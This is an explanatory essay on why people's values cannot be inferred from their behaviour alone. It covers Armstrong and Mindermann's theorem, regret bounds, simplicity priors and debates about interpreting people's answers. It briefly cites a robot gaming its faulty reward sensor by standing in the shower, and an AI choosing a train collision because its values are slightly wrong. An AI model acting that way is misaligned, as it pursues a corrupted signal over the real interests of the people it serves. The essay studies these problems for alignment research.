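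The remaining ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call experimental, comes from watching an agent in too few environments. Suppose a mouse always turns left in a maze with cheese on the left. It may want the cheese or it may prefer turning left, and moving the cheese to the right will show which. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward function, apart from its units. The exception is an agent that is indifferent to everything, because it may behave in any way.

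Later results need even fewer environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that choose with a known kind of randomness. If two such agents share a reward function but face suitably different environments, or differ in how much they discount the future, their behaviour determines the reward function up to an added constant.

All these results assume that the observer knows the planner. Amin and Singh's mouse is perfectly rational, so it goes to whatever it wants. But a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses the worst available option would go to the cheese in every maze, just as a rational mouse that loves cheese would. The experimenter therefore can't tell the two apart by moving the cheese. Each new maze adds situations to the policy, but the negated pair can be extended to cover them as easily as the original pair.

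Armstrong and Mindermann therefore present their result as a further source of ambiguity, which arises when the agent may be irrational and which observing it in more environments need not remove. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction. They determine exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard planners, and treat learning the planner and the reward function together from a single stream of behaviour as a separate problem, to which Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility results apply. They also expect that no model of how people turn preferences into behaviour will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. If so, observers of people never fully meet the conditions that the older results require.

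How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate point out that a machine that is learning to imitate someone can use a false reward function as long as it helps with the imitation. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission similarly objected that the usual methods perform well enough even though they may not recover the true reward. That fairly describes much engineering practice, but it does not help a machine that is supposed to improve on the saver's own decisions.

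Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In their version, the "is" is a person's behaviour and the "ought" is the person's reward function, which cannot be inferred from the behaviour without an assumption about how values influence behaviour. The logic is the same, but Hume was writing about morality, and someone who thinks the saver's wants are facts about her mind would put them on the "is" side. The theorem would still hold on that view, because it concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour, and her behaviour would leave those facts open.

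### What a wrong interpretation can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann use *regret* to measure how badly a machine might serve someone. Regret is the difference between the best total score the person could have had and the score they end up with, both calculated using the person's true reward function.

Suppose a machine has one decision to make for the saver, whether to lock her account or leave it open, and each option scores somewhere between −1 and 1. If the machine locks the account when locking scores −1 and leaving it open scores 1, the regret is 2, the maximum. A machine that always leaves the account open risks the same regret, because the scores could be the other way round. If the machine tosses a fair coin, the expected score in either case is 0 and the best available is 1, so the regret is 1. When the two scores are closer together, the regret from tossing a coin is smaller.

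No rule can guarantee an expected regret below 1. If the machine locks the account with probability *q*, its expected regret is 2*q* when she scores open at 1 and locked at −1, and 2(1 − *q*) when the scores are reversed. The larger of these is at least 1, and equals 1 only when *q* is one half.

The coin takes no account of anything the saver has ever said or done, yet nothing that the machine observes can improve on its guarantee. The general theorem extends this to any number of decisions. Whatever policy a machine adopts, its worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy possible:

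Reg(π) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′), where the maximum is over all policies π′.

The proof starts with the reward function that has the widest gap between the best and worst achievable totals. If the machine's total falls in the lower half of that gap, its regret is at least half the gap. If the total falls in the upper half, multiplying every score by −1 moves it to the lower half, and the same bound holds. By Theorem 1, both reward functions are compatible with whatever the machine has observed, so the machine does no better by considering only compatible reward functions.

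The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which considers a robot whose reward sensor may be faulty. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower. Water may have short-circuited the sensor, but if any fault is possible, the shower reading may be correct and the reading for baking cakes wrong. For every world the robot might be in, there is another in which the true rewards are reversed and a different fault produces identical readings. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the robot's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so any gain in one world is an equal loss in the other.

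In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the unknown planner takes the place of the faulty sensor. A NeurIPS reviewer thought the two theorems were so similar that the later one added little, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more emphasis on simplicity. But Everitt and colleagues let the machine act at random, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is for machines that always make the same choice in the same situation. With the saver's single decision, such a machine risks the full regret of 2. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem and an example in which a machine can be in one of two places and does not know which is good. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever place is good.

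These results describe the worst case and include reward functions that no human has ever had, so they do not imply that a machine with sensible guesses about people would do badly. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because if every kind of fault is possible, the readings have no connection with the truth. They treat it as a reason to state precisely how the readings and the truth are related.

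The saver's table shows how much worse off she could be if a machine acted on the wrong pair. If the weak-will scores are correct, the best possible total over the interview and the bank is 2. A machine that acted on the greedy or the anti-greedy pair would get her 1, and one that acted on the negated pair would get her 0, the lowest possible.

Even a reward function that is nearly right can be dangerous if a powerful machine optimises for it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches. The people in charge value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. The AI agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1, so it chooses the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect,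 a test that tolerates disagreement about even a single state can let through an AI whose values lead to the worst outcome. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that we cannot infer preferences from behaviour alone, and partly for this reason they expect machines to have to work with approximations. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does allow inference from behaviour combined with assumptions.

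### Whether the simplest pair is the right one

Other "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no method of learning works without assumptions, tend to matter much less once we assume that simple explanations are more likely. Physicists dismiss the angels on these grounds. Armstrong at first thought that the same assumption might help with human values. It is attractive because it is not specific to people, so a machine could use it without anyone having to say what people are like.

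The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. A million nines in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits will reproduce them. We can turn this measure into a rule for learning by halving an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit in its program.

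The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single letter stands for the correct account of the saver's values, making that account extremely simple. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such tricks by requiring the language to be *reasonable*, meaning that a few basic operations on planners and reward functions take little code. The operations are attaching a reward function of all zeros to a planner, attaching the greedy planner to a reward function, running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, reversing the signs of a pair, and turning a policy into either the indifferent planner or the greedy reward function. The language is *c*-reasonable if the combinations of these operations that build the degenerate and negated pairs never add more than *c* bits.

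In any such language, the degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the simplest compatible pair. This is because running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function gives the person's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into a degenerate pair. The greedy reward function, for example, computes what the person would do, compares it with the action in question, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

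Suppose the shortest program for the saver's policy is a million bits long and each operation takes at most 100 bits. The indifferent pair then takes at most a few hundred bits more than a million. No compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits, because one more operation turns any compatible pair into the policy. A preference for simplicity will therefore overwhelmingly favour the degenerate pairs if the correct pair takes 1,050,000 bits, but it might select the correct pair if that pair takes almost exactly a million.

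Even in that case, simplicity would be a poor reason to prefer the correct pair to its negation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a pair and its negation differ in complexity by at most *c* bits, because one operation reverses the signs and repeating it restores the original. For the saver, the descriptions "picks the higher score in the interview and the lower score at the bank" and "picks the lower score in the interview and the higher score at the bank" are the same length. If one pair were a few bits shorter in some language, the machine would favour it because of how that language handles minus signs, which has nothing to do with the saver.

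The greedy pair can be slow to run because, for each available action, its planner has to compute again what the person would do. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures of complexity that also count running time. The indifferent pair does well on these measures because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair can be almost as fast if its planner can read the reward function's code, recognise its form and skip the repetition.

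Others had suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could still divide the situations into two groups and use the indifferent pair for one and the greedy pair for the other. The saver, for example, would be indifferent at the bank and greedy in interviews. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason why a sensible pair would be simpler than this mixture.

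No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so developers of machine-learning systems instead use *regularisation*, a family of techniques that penalise complicated models during training. The AI researcher Rohin Shah writes in a note on the repost that the proof does not clearly extend to regularisation, but that it suggests regularisation would not be enough either.

### The conjecture that the right pair is complex

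The proofs do not establish whether the pair that people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is, and conjecture that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair for a human policy is not close to being the simplest compatible pair (Conjecture 9). If they are right, a machine that looked for the simplest explanation of a person would reject the correct pair, not just fail to distinguish it from its rivals.

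Armstrong and Mindermann had tried to prove something similar in the earlier draft. For each situation, they took the score of the action the person chooses and subtracted the highest score available. For the saver under the weak-will pair, the result is 0 in the interview and −1 at the bank, so it records where she goes wrong. For the degenerate pairs, the record is the same in every situation, 0 for the indifferent and greedy pairs and −1 for the anti-greedy pair. A sensible account of a real person would produce a long and irregular record of mistakes, biases and short-term sacrifices. They showed that if describing this record takes enough extra code, even given the policy, then the sensible pair must be more complex than the degenerate ones.

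The theorem depends heavily on that "if", and they acknowledged that a simple way of calculating the record from the policy would undermine it. The reviewer who had compared their bound with the earlier one called this a strong assumption without justification, and added that the constant in the theorem might be large enough to make the result unimpressive. Their reply about the assumption convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score. The final version replaces the theorem with a conjecture, supported by three informal arguments.

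One argument is that human values and irrationality are both very complicated. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases, and a sensible account of both would have to include these biases along with everything that people care about.

A sensible pair also contains more information than the policy does. It determines everything the saver does, whether each action was a mistake, and how bad the mistake was. The degenerate pairs contain only the policy and a few lines of code. This doesn't by itself show that the sensible pair needs a longer program, because a short program can produce a great deal of information. But if it does need one, the extra code would have to describe the saver's mistakes.

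The last argument is that economists, psychologists and philosophers have long tried to separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it, and none has found a simple procedure. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people do not search for theories by working through computer programs in order of length.

Critics have objected to all three arguments, mainly because even the simplest pair that generates an extremely complex policy can be extremely complex. The conjecture remains unproved, but Theorem 1, the regret bound and the near-equality of a pair and its negation do not depend on it.

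Armstrong and Mindermann still think that simplicity is useful once a normative assumption is in place. Suppose we tell the machine that the contestant's blushing and swearing mean they failed to get something they wanted. It is simpler for most episodes of shame to mean roughly the same thing than for each to mean something different. A machine built to favour simple explanations could then apply what it learned from the spelling contest to other embarrassments, without a person labelling every one.

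## Whether simplicity or a view inside the brain fills the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the planner-reward pair people would endorse is more complex than its degenerate rivals, so they dismiss simplicity as a way to identify that pair. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks their grounds are weak because the same reasoning would imply that physicists could not find the laws of nature.

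### The parallel with physics

Physicists also explain what they observe with a pair. The initial conditions, C, describe the universe at the start, and the laws, L, determine how it changes from then on. Together they produce everything that ever happens, E, so L(C) = E, just as p(R) = π. Kokotajlo builds degenerate pairs for E. In one, the universe starts empty and the "laws" are a list of every event. In another, the initial conditions already contain all of history and the laws do nothing. We can specify either pair by using the true laws to compute the history and then relabeling the result, so neither takes many more bits than the simplest pair.

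Armstrong and Mindermann's informal arguments also apply to physics. Physics is complicated, its laws answer questions that the actual history leaves open, and physicists have searched for those laws for centuries without finishing. If these facts were enough to show that simplicity fails, an AI scientist relying on simplicity could not work out whether posting nuclear launch codes online would have led anyone to launch a weapon. Kokotajlo predicts that most philosophers of science would find this a poor argument, even those who agree with its conclusion.

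He then describes what he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which Armstrong and Mindermann would need to rule out. It holds that the pair people would endorse is the simplest way to generate the person's policy. Suppose the shortest program for the saver's policy represents what she wants and then computes how she pursues it. Building the indifferent pair, which puts everything into the planner, would require adding a little code to that program. A machine that searched programs from shortest to longest would therefore find the right pair first. The proof that degenerate pairs lie within a few bits of the simplest one is consistent with this hypothesis.

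Armstrong replied with an analogy to two files, each compressed as much as possible. The first unpacks into a picture, and the second unpacks into the same picture plus another, complicated one. The second file has to be bigger unless the original picture largely determines the added picture. The original picture stands for the saver's policy, and the added picture stands for a complete record of her biases, which a sensible pair contains and a degenerate pair lacks. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the conclusion, because if his hypothesis is true, the program that generates her policy already contains the record, and the second file is hardly bigger. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but nobody has found a simple way to get from a policy to its biases, and he took that as evidence against it.

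Kokotajlo shows that the conjecture needs a better argument, but not that it is false. He does not believe the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis himself.

### What physicists do not have to decide

Armstrong also thinks the comparison with physics fails. A physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power could predict the world completely, but someone who knew the saver's whole policy would still have to decide what she values. Kokotajlo replied that prediction is only part of physics. A physicist who knew everything that ever happens would still have to separate the laws from the initial conditions to say what would have happened if things had started differently.

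This is true, but a policy already covers situations that never arise. It includes what the saver would do if the bank tripled its interest rate, so finding that out doesn't require separating her values from her planner. The separation matters only for judging what would be good for her.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay agreed with him that the argument applies to physics, and concluded that simplicity probably fails there too. If searching for the simplest laws did reveal what would have happened under other conditions, the commenter thought this would be because the universe runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting state. The commenter would be "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that they tried to maximise and that drove their behaviour.

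Kokotajlo pointed out that Armstrong and Mindermann do not argue for this difference in their paper, but he expects something similar. He thinks better theories of the mind will probably explain behaviour with many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on, and he doubts simplicity could settle that debate.

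### How much simplicity can exclude

Armstrong told Kokotajlo that two bits of information would exclude the degenerate pairs, but that other pairs almost as bad would remain. Kokotajlo replied that if the sensible pair is the simplest, there is nothing to exclude, because a bad pair made by modifying it will be longer.

That works for a machine that accepts only the shortest explanation, but a machine that weighs every explanation by its probability has a further problem. A pair that takes ten more bits to describe than the right pair starts out about a thousand times less probable, but ten bits can also distinguish about a thousand such pairs, so together they could be about as probable as the right one.

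Kokotajlo has a harder time answering the negated pair, which takes almost the same number of bits as the original. He replied that one can reverse the parts of any theory so that the changes cancel out, and that simplicity is still useful in other fields. Often the reversed theory is the original with an unnecessary reversal added, which makes it slightly longer. But the saver's weak-will pair and its negation are equally short to describe, so neither is the other with a reversal added.

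Physicists face a similar choice with electric charge. Calling electrons positive and protons negative would leave every prediction unchanged, so they settled the signs by convention. A machine that settled the sign of the saver's values by convention might work against her at every step. Such choices are usually harmless in physics, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, the essay that compares relativity with a theory in which angels push particles, notes one exception. An agent that cared about the angels' welfare might act differently depending on which theory it believed, and no observation could correct it.

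Simplicity may also not be a guide to the truth at all. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued that a branch of learning theory often cited in its support would equally justify favouring the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann left out key parts of the theory that rule out his "anti-Occam" algorithms. But they defend the theory as a practical basis for designing algorithms, not as a proof that simple hypotheses are true. The theory concerns how well a hypothesis chosen from limited data will predict new cases. All the compatible pairs predict the saver perfectly, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one.

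Kokotajlo gives a plausible example of using simplicity to work out what somebody wants. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. Anyone who believes him needs a separate explanation for each of these facts. It is simpler to suppose that he wants people to think he cares, and many of us would conclude that. The same reasoning supports the view that the saver only gives the respectable answer.

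However, this compares only two common motives and assumes that the man is fairly good at getting what he wants. It would be about as simple to suppose that he wants people to think him heartless and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. We never consider that explanation, because we know what people are like. We use that knowledge, not simplicity, to draw up a short list of human motives, and simplicity can then help us choose from it.

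### Counting running time

Kokotajlo also worries about measuring simplicity by program length alone. In a universe with simple laws, intelligent beings could evolve, simulate our world, and write out one person's policy in flaming letters. "Run this universe until the letters appear, then read them" could be a very short program for that policy, although it has nothing to do with the person's mind. Because the program would take an extremely long time to run, he suggests that a *speed prior*, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones, would be better suited to finding the workings of a finite mind.

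Armstrong and Mindermann consider two ways of doing this:

Kt = length + log(running time)

KT = length + running time

Under Kt, doubling the running time adds one bit, so if the saver had 1,000 actions, the greedy pair's repeated computations would add only about ten bits. KT penalises slowness far more heavily, so under that measure the greedy pair needs the shortcut that skips the repetition. Neither measure counts against the indifferent pair.

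Kokotajlo gives the same reply as before, that the right pair might have the best combination of length and speed, and the proofs don't exclude this. The commenter, though, had little more faith in speed priors than in ordinary simplicity. Speed priors also don't favor the original pair over its negation, which runs about as fast.

### Three levels of access

Theorem 1 assumes that the observer knows only the person's policy, so it does not cover evidence from inside the brain. Two people could behave identically in every situation while their brains worked differently, and they might want different things.

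*Learning human preferences*, an essay by Armstrong, distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent:

- *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the policy alone.
- *White-box* knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the behaviour. The observer can see the parts and how they affect each other, but the parts have no meaningful names.
- *Structured white-box* knowledge includes the names, so the observer knows which part contains beliefs, which contains preferences, and which selects actions.

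Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because one can always add steps that do nothing. Engineers who reconstruct a system from its behaviour usually pick whichever model suits their purpose, and Armstrong thinks simplicity is very effective at this stage. When the system is a brain, scientists can also look inside it.

Armstrong thinks simplicity fails when we try to name the parts. Suppose the saver's brain has two modules that respond to what she observes, and both feed into a third that selects her actions. We could call the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", or swap the names, and the diagram would be the same. We could also move the boundaries, shrinking the first two modules until they only pass information along and counting everything else as selecting actions. The result is very close to the indifferent pair. Armstrong argues that this description is simpler than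 a sensible one, because nobody has to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

Kokotajlo's hypothesis could survive this if the shortest program for a person already came in separate parts, since marking the boundaries would then add nothing to its length. One reader of the essay supported him with the example of two hockey teams switching ends for the second period, when each starts attacking the goal it had been defending. This change is easier to describe if we treat what the teams want separately from how they play. Armstrong replied that the same division might not be simple for a machine without human theory of mind, though he agreed that it might be and that the question deserved empirical work. The hockey example is a good reason to think that aims help to compress descriptions of behaviour. It does not help determine the sign of those aims, because a team that wanted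 to concede and was hopeless at it would also change direction.

Armstrong's own solution is to say more about what the names mean. Preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a module that changes with every new observation is probably not the one for preferences. For people, one could add that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Somebody has to supply these assumptions, and some will have exceptions. The saver's wish for a holiday, for example, may come and go in an afternoon, while her belief that she will live to 90 may last for decades.

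### A hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game that shows both what a view inside the brain can add and what it leaves open. Alice is playing against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards are another king, two tens, a queen and a seven. Only the other two tens would beat her hand. If Bob's cards were random, he would have a 1 in 990 chance of holding both, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and let him win.

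*Poker example*, where the case first appeared, gives two explanations for why Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to Bob, believe he has the tens, and want to put him in a good mood by losing to him.

Her algorithm could distinguish them. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* gives her two ways of estimating her chance of winning, one based on the cards and the other on Bob's behaviour. Say that the cards suggest 0.999 and his behaviour suggests 0.2. The algorithm then compares the estimate with one half, and there are four possibilities:

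| Estimate she uses | She calls if it is | What she does | Apparent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards (0.999) | above 0.5 | calls | Wants money and expects to win |
| Bob's behaviour (0.2) | above 0.5 | folds | Wants money and expects to lose |
| Cards (0.999) | below 0.5 | folds | Wants Bob to win and thinks her hand is better |
| Bob's behaviour (0.2) | below 0.5 | calls | Wants Bob to win and thinks his hand is better |

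Someone who sees only that Alice calls cannot choose between the first row and the last. Someone who sees the code can.

One objection is that we could watch Alice play other hands, including some in which she knows Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* answers this objection by considering an Alice who is not human. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could probably work out what a human Alice wanted from her behaviour elsewhere, but only because we already assume a great deal about people.

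The code, too, settles what Alice wants only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no variable names. In the last row, the number that falls as Bob grows more confident is named "chance of winning". Suppose Alice thinks that Bob is a bluffer who acts confident when his cards are poor. Then a better name would be "chance that Bob's hand is better", and calling when the number is low is a way to make money. The same code would then describe an Alice who wants to win instead of one who wants to lose.

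*Part II* suggests evidence that would justify naming the number. The number probably estimates her chance of winning if it goes up for a given behaviour after Bob behaves that way and turns out to have a weak hand, and goes down after he turns out to have a strong one. It would also help if the number rose when her own cards were better.

Sometimes we need the wider context to tell what a person's mental model is for. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to get Alice to pick "dolphin", but she picks "New York", which is on the coast. Suppose that her model of how Bob associates words gets worse with every round. Taken alone, the model could just as well be interpreted as a means of losing the game. But if it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she thinks about Bob, it is more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand him and failing. Brain scans can provide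 some of this context for people, because they show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts and images.

Armstrong expects that once an algorithm is rich enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few ways of naming its parts will make sense. This is convincing for beliefs, which can be compared with facts such as Bob's cards, but preferences have no such facts to match. Even if Alice's estimate is accurate and she calls when it is above one half, she might want to lose and always choose the wrong action for that goal. To exclude this, we have to assume that people want whatever they steer towards, given what they believe. That seems safe with Alice, but it begs the question with the saver, because anyone who thinks her weak-willed believes that at the bank she steers away from what she wants.

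### A part of the brain or a description of it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, raised a more basic question about naming the parts, which was whether any of them is "preferences" at all. The brain might contain quantities *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, and a person's preferences might be some function of them, *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, …), that only observers calculate. Another reader replied that every model is in some observer's head, so this objection isn't specific to preferences. Armstrong agreed with Byrnes that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought this interpretation might turn out to be a natural one once we had defined preferences carefully enough.

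Armstrong defends this view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for a program that plays Go. Armstrong's *preference stance* also attributes wants to an agent, but its purpose is to find out what would satisfy them, and the agent may be bad at pursuing them. People confuse the two stances because sensing what somebody wants, through empathy, also helps us predict what they will do. He argues that this is a fact about how human minds work, and that an observer without empathy would have no reason to divide people up in the same way. Similarly, he says, "Thor is angry" seemed a simple explanation of thunder to people who were used to explaining each other by their moods, but it is much more complex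 than electromagnetism.

The post was a response to a commenter called Veedrac, who had argued that a theorem about mathematical functions leaves open whether a real person competently pursuing good outcomes is simpler than one incompetently pursuing bad ones. In the comments, a realist objected that there are facts about what people prefer. The realist would rather have a happy and meaningful life than one of pure agony, and said that anyone who denies this is wrong. We can represent temperature with numbers that rise or fall as things get hotter, and simplicity favours neither scale, but some things are still hotter than others. If you actually saw Thor in the sky throwing lightning, his anger would be the reasonable explanation, and people do have brains.

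The comparison with temperature is a fair criticism of any inference from "many reward functions fit" to "there is no fact about what she wants". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem proves only the first claim. But a physicist can tell which of two objects is hotter without choosing a scale, because heat flows from the hotter to the colder. The realist needs something in people that could settle facts about preferences in a similar way, and suggests feelings, on the grounds that suffering is bad and happiness is good. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us. The discussion ends with the realist asking the right question, which is whether this would still be true if the observer were superintelligent and fully understood conscious experience.

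An appeal to feelings needs an account of how feelings relate to values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers a detailed one based on reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what an agent receives now, and the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. Sotala suggests that as people learn which kinds of situation lead to reward, they form concepts of those situations and come to value them for their own sake. The brain may record this value partly in the good or bad feeling that goes with each concept. On this account, the saver's values would include whatever "a secure old age" has come to feel like to her.

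There is some evidence that feelings behave as this account requires. If the account is right, value should depend on an animal's needs, and rats that usually dislike very salty food do come to like it when they are short of salt. Value should also spread to whatever leads to a good or bad outcome. Someone who has been attacked in a street may become afraid just thinking about walking there, and someone who avoids zoos because of the snakes may start to dread any occasion when a friend might suggest a visit.

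Sotala also gives an example in which choices alone are misleading. Researchers showed young children a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and told them they would get the treats on the tray they did *not* point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with more treats, even though they understood the rule. Their choices suggest that they preferred fewer treats. An account of what went on in their heads could show that they wanted more but could not stop themselves from pointing at the fuller tray. A friend might say something similar about the saver.

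But no single quantity in the brain is obviously value. Sotala cites work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting something and liking it depend on distinct processes, so an intervention can suppress one without changing the other. Suppose a scan showed that the saver craves the cash when she reaches the counter but gets little pleasure from it afterwards. Sotala would give more weight to the lack of pleasure, on the grounds that wanting without liking is closer to a compulsion. This would favour the view that she is weak-willed.

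Sotala calls this choice an intuition and a preliminary conjecture. It is a normative assumption, like those people make about behaviour, and it has exceptions. For example, someone who sits up every night with a dying parent may not like doing it at all and still value it more than anything else they do.

Byrnes's account of motivation leads to a similar difficulty. He thinks reward signals in the brain, along with other things, strongly influence which goals a person pursues. Many people would refuse a device that stimulated their reward circuits directly, so they are not trying to maximise the signal that helped form their goals. Finding the saver's reward circuits might explain how she came to want a secure old age, or a holiday, without showing which of the two should count for more.

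Even calling a pattern of brain activity "liking" requires evidence from outside the brain. Researchers have to match the pattern to something they already take as a sign of pleasure, such as an animal's reaction to a sweet taste or a person saying they are enjoying themselves. If the saver says she feels happy when she thinks about her pension, researchers still need to know whether she means it.

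## Why answers must be interpreted before they can inform

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to answers as well as cash withdrawals, even though only answers have a meaning. An observer can know exactly which words the saver will use without treating any of them as information about what she wants.

### Treating every answer as a move

People often speak to get something done. Someone who says "I'm fine" to a colleague in the corridor is usually returning a greeting, whatever the state of their health. To regard an utterance as a *speech act* is to regard it as something done for a purpose, and not as a report to be taken literally. An AI that assumed people were perfectly rational could interpret everything they say about their values in this way:

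| What the saver says | Taken literally | Taken as a rational speaker's move |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to save for old age." | She values a secure old age. | She wants the interviewer's respect. |
| "I'm weak-willed about money." | Her withdrawals are mistakes. | She wants people to forgive her spending. |
| "I regret taking the money out." | She would undo it if she could. | She wants her mother to stop complaining. |
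| "I'm being completely honest." | Her other answers are true. | She wants the interviewer to stop probing. |

If she writes "I'm weak-willed" in a diary that nobody else will read, the AI can suppose that she likes to think of herself as meaning well. All these motives are common, and she may really have one or two of them. But the AI can explain everything she says this way, so none of her answers will contradict its explanations.

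### Labels for lies and mistakes

Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* describes labelling insincere answers, so that an AI can discount them, as "just asking humans again, at a meta level". Speakers can't reliably label their own answers, because someone who falsely says "I am not racist" may well add "I am telling the truth in the previous statement". If other people do the labelling, the AI uses the biases of one group to assess the biases of another. The saver's sister, for example, may call her insincere out of an old resentment. A friend could tell the AI whether the sister is being fair, but then the AI would need to know whether to believe the friend. Developers can stop checking at any level, but they then have to take somebody's answer at face value.

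Looking for contradictions cannot reveal errors without labels, because two answers contradict each other only if they concern situations that are alike in every way that matters. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one answer looks like a mistake. But Armstrong usually prefers cereal to curry in the morning and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody thinks this irrational. Somebody has to decide that the time of day matters to what a person wants to eat, and that a random number does not matter to what a keyboard is worth. Armstrong concludes that a theory of rationality is mainly a theory of what doesn't or shouldn't matter.

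Another response is to accept that the labels are faulty and collect a great many of them. Armstrong calls this procedure P. It trains a model, with some form of regularisation, on people's statements about values, chosen by some criteria, and on statements about those statements, such as "he only says that to please his wife". Armstrong asks whether you would be comfortable with P as the *definition* of human values.

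Armstrong asks about P as a definition of values because there is nothing independent to compare its output with. Later evidence could show that an estimate was wrong, but here that evidence would be more statements, which P would also interpret. Suppose that nearly everyone, including the labellers, thinks decent people want to save. P might then treat anyone who says they would rather spend as joking or weak-willed. If P defines values, that interpretation is correct, and people who really would rather spend are wrong about themselves. He thinks P is not completely useless but "probably has some hideous edge case failures".

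In Armstrong's own proposal, the AI learns to recognise important emotions and personal narratives before it turns to people's answers. He suspects this would be more stable than P. The AI would use those categories to work out which answers were reliable, so nobody would have to mark them. He hopes it could also uncover subconscious preferences that people would endorse if they knew about them. He has no experiments to support these hunches.

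### An alien who trusts the wrong answers

Armstrong also tells a story about an intelligent alien who studies humans but starts with the wrong idea of when they are sincere. The story responds to a question from Rohin Shah. Armstrong had suggested that humans might be unable to learn how alien minds work, and Shah had asked whether this could be true even of a very intelligent human.

The alien notices that what people say depends on whether they are in public or private, and on whether they are emotional or calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak in public with strong emotion, so she assumes humans are too. She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, which fits the praise. She decides the mockery is a speech act, perhaps one that helps friends bond. When somebody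 writes calmly that strong emotion is authentic, she concludes that people occasionally tell some truth even in calm moods, which she considers irrational. She knows that public emotional speech is full of contradictions, but she has theories that explain them and imply that the contradictions in calm private speech are a bigger problem.

Suppose somebody tries to correct her. They would naturally take her aside and explain calmly that people are more sincere in conversations like this one. She gives the explanation no weight because it is calm and private. She may even agree, because she has learned that people do so out of courtesy in such conversations. The person leaves thinking the explanation worked, and may not find out for a long time that it didn't, because she states her real opinions only in public and with emotion.

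The person then makes an impassioned public speech. The alien has no reason to prefer it to other people's impassioned speeches that contradict it. She has some reason to discount it, because the speaker planned it calmly in private and it sounds odd. So she adds an exception to her theory, that public emotional speech is insincere when it expresses ideas people arrived at in private. The exception is true, but Armstrong points out that learning it has made her misunderstanding worse.

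People also have a poor grasp of how their own minds work, and much of what they first tell the alien will therefore be wrong or incomplete, which gives her another reason to ignore them. Anthropologists studying another culture face a similar problem, and they deal with it by living as members of the culture instead of just asking questions. But they bring a human theory of mind, while the alien has only her own.

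One reader was surprised by her confidence and thought someone in her position should be very unsure. Being unsure would sometimes help her. Suppose she thinks sincere speech is nine times as likely to be the public, emotional kind as the private kind. Someone then tells her in private to trust private speech. If she expects to hear this 80 per cent of the time when private speech is sincere, and 20 per cent of the time when it is only courtesy, her odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, and a few more such conversations will change her mind. But if she expects courtesy to produce the same words 80 per cent of the time, her odds stay at 9 to 1 however many people tell her this. Each exception she adds to her theory brings her closer to this second case.

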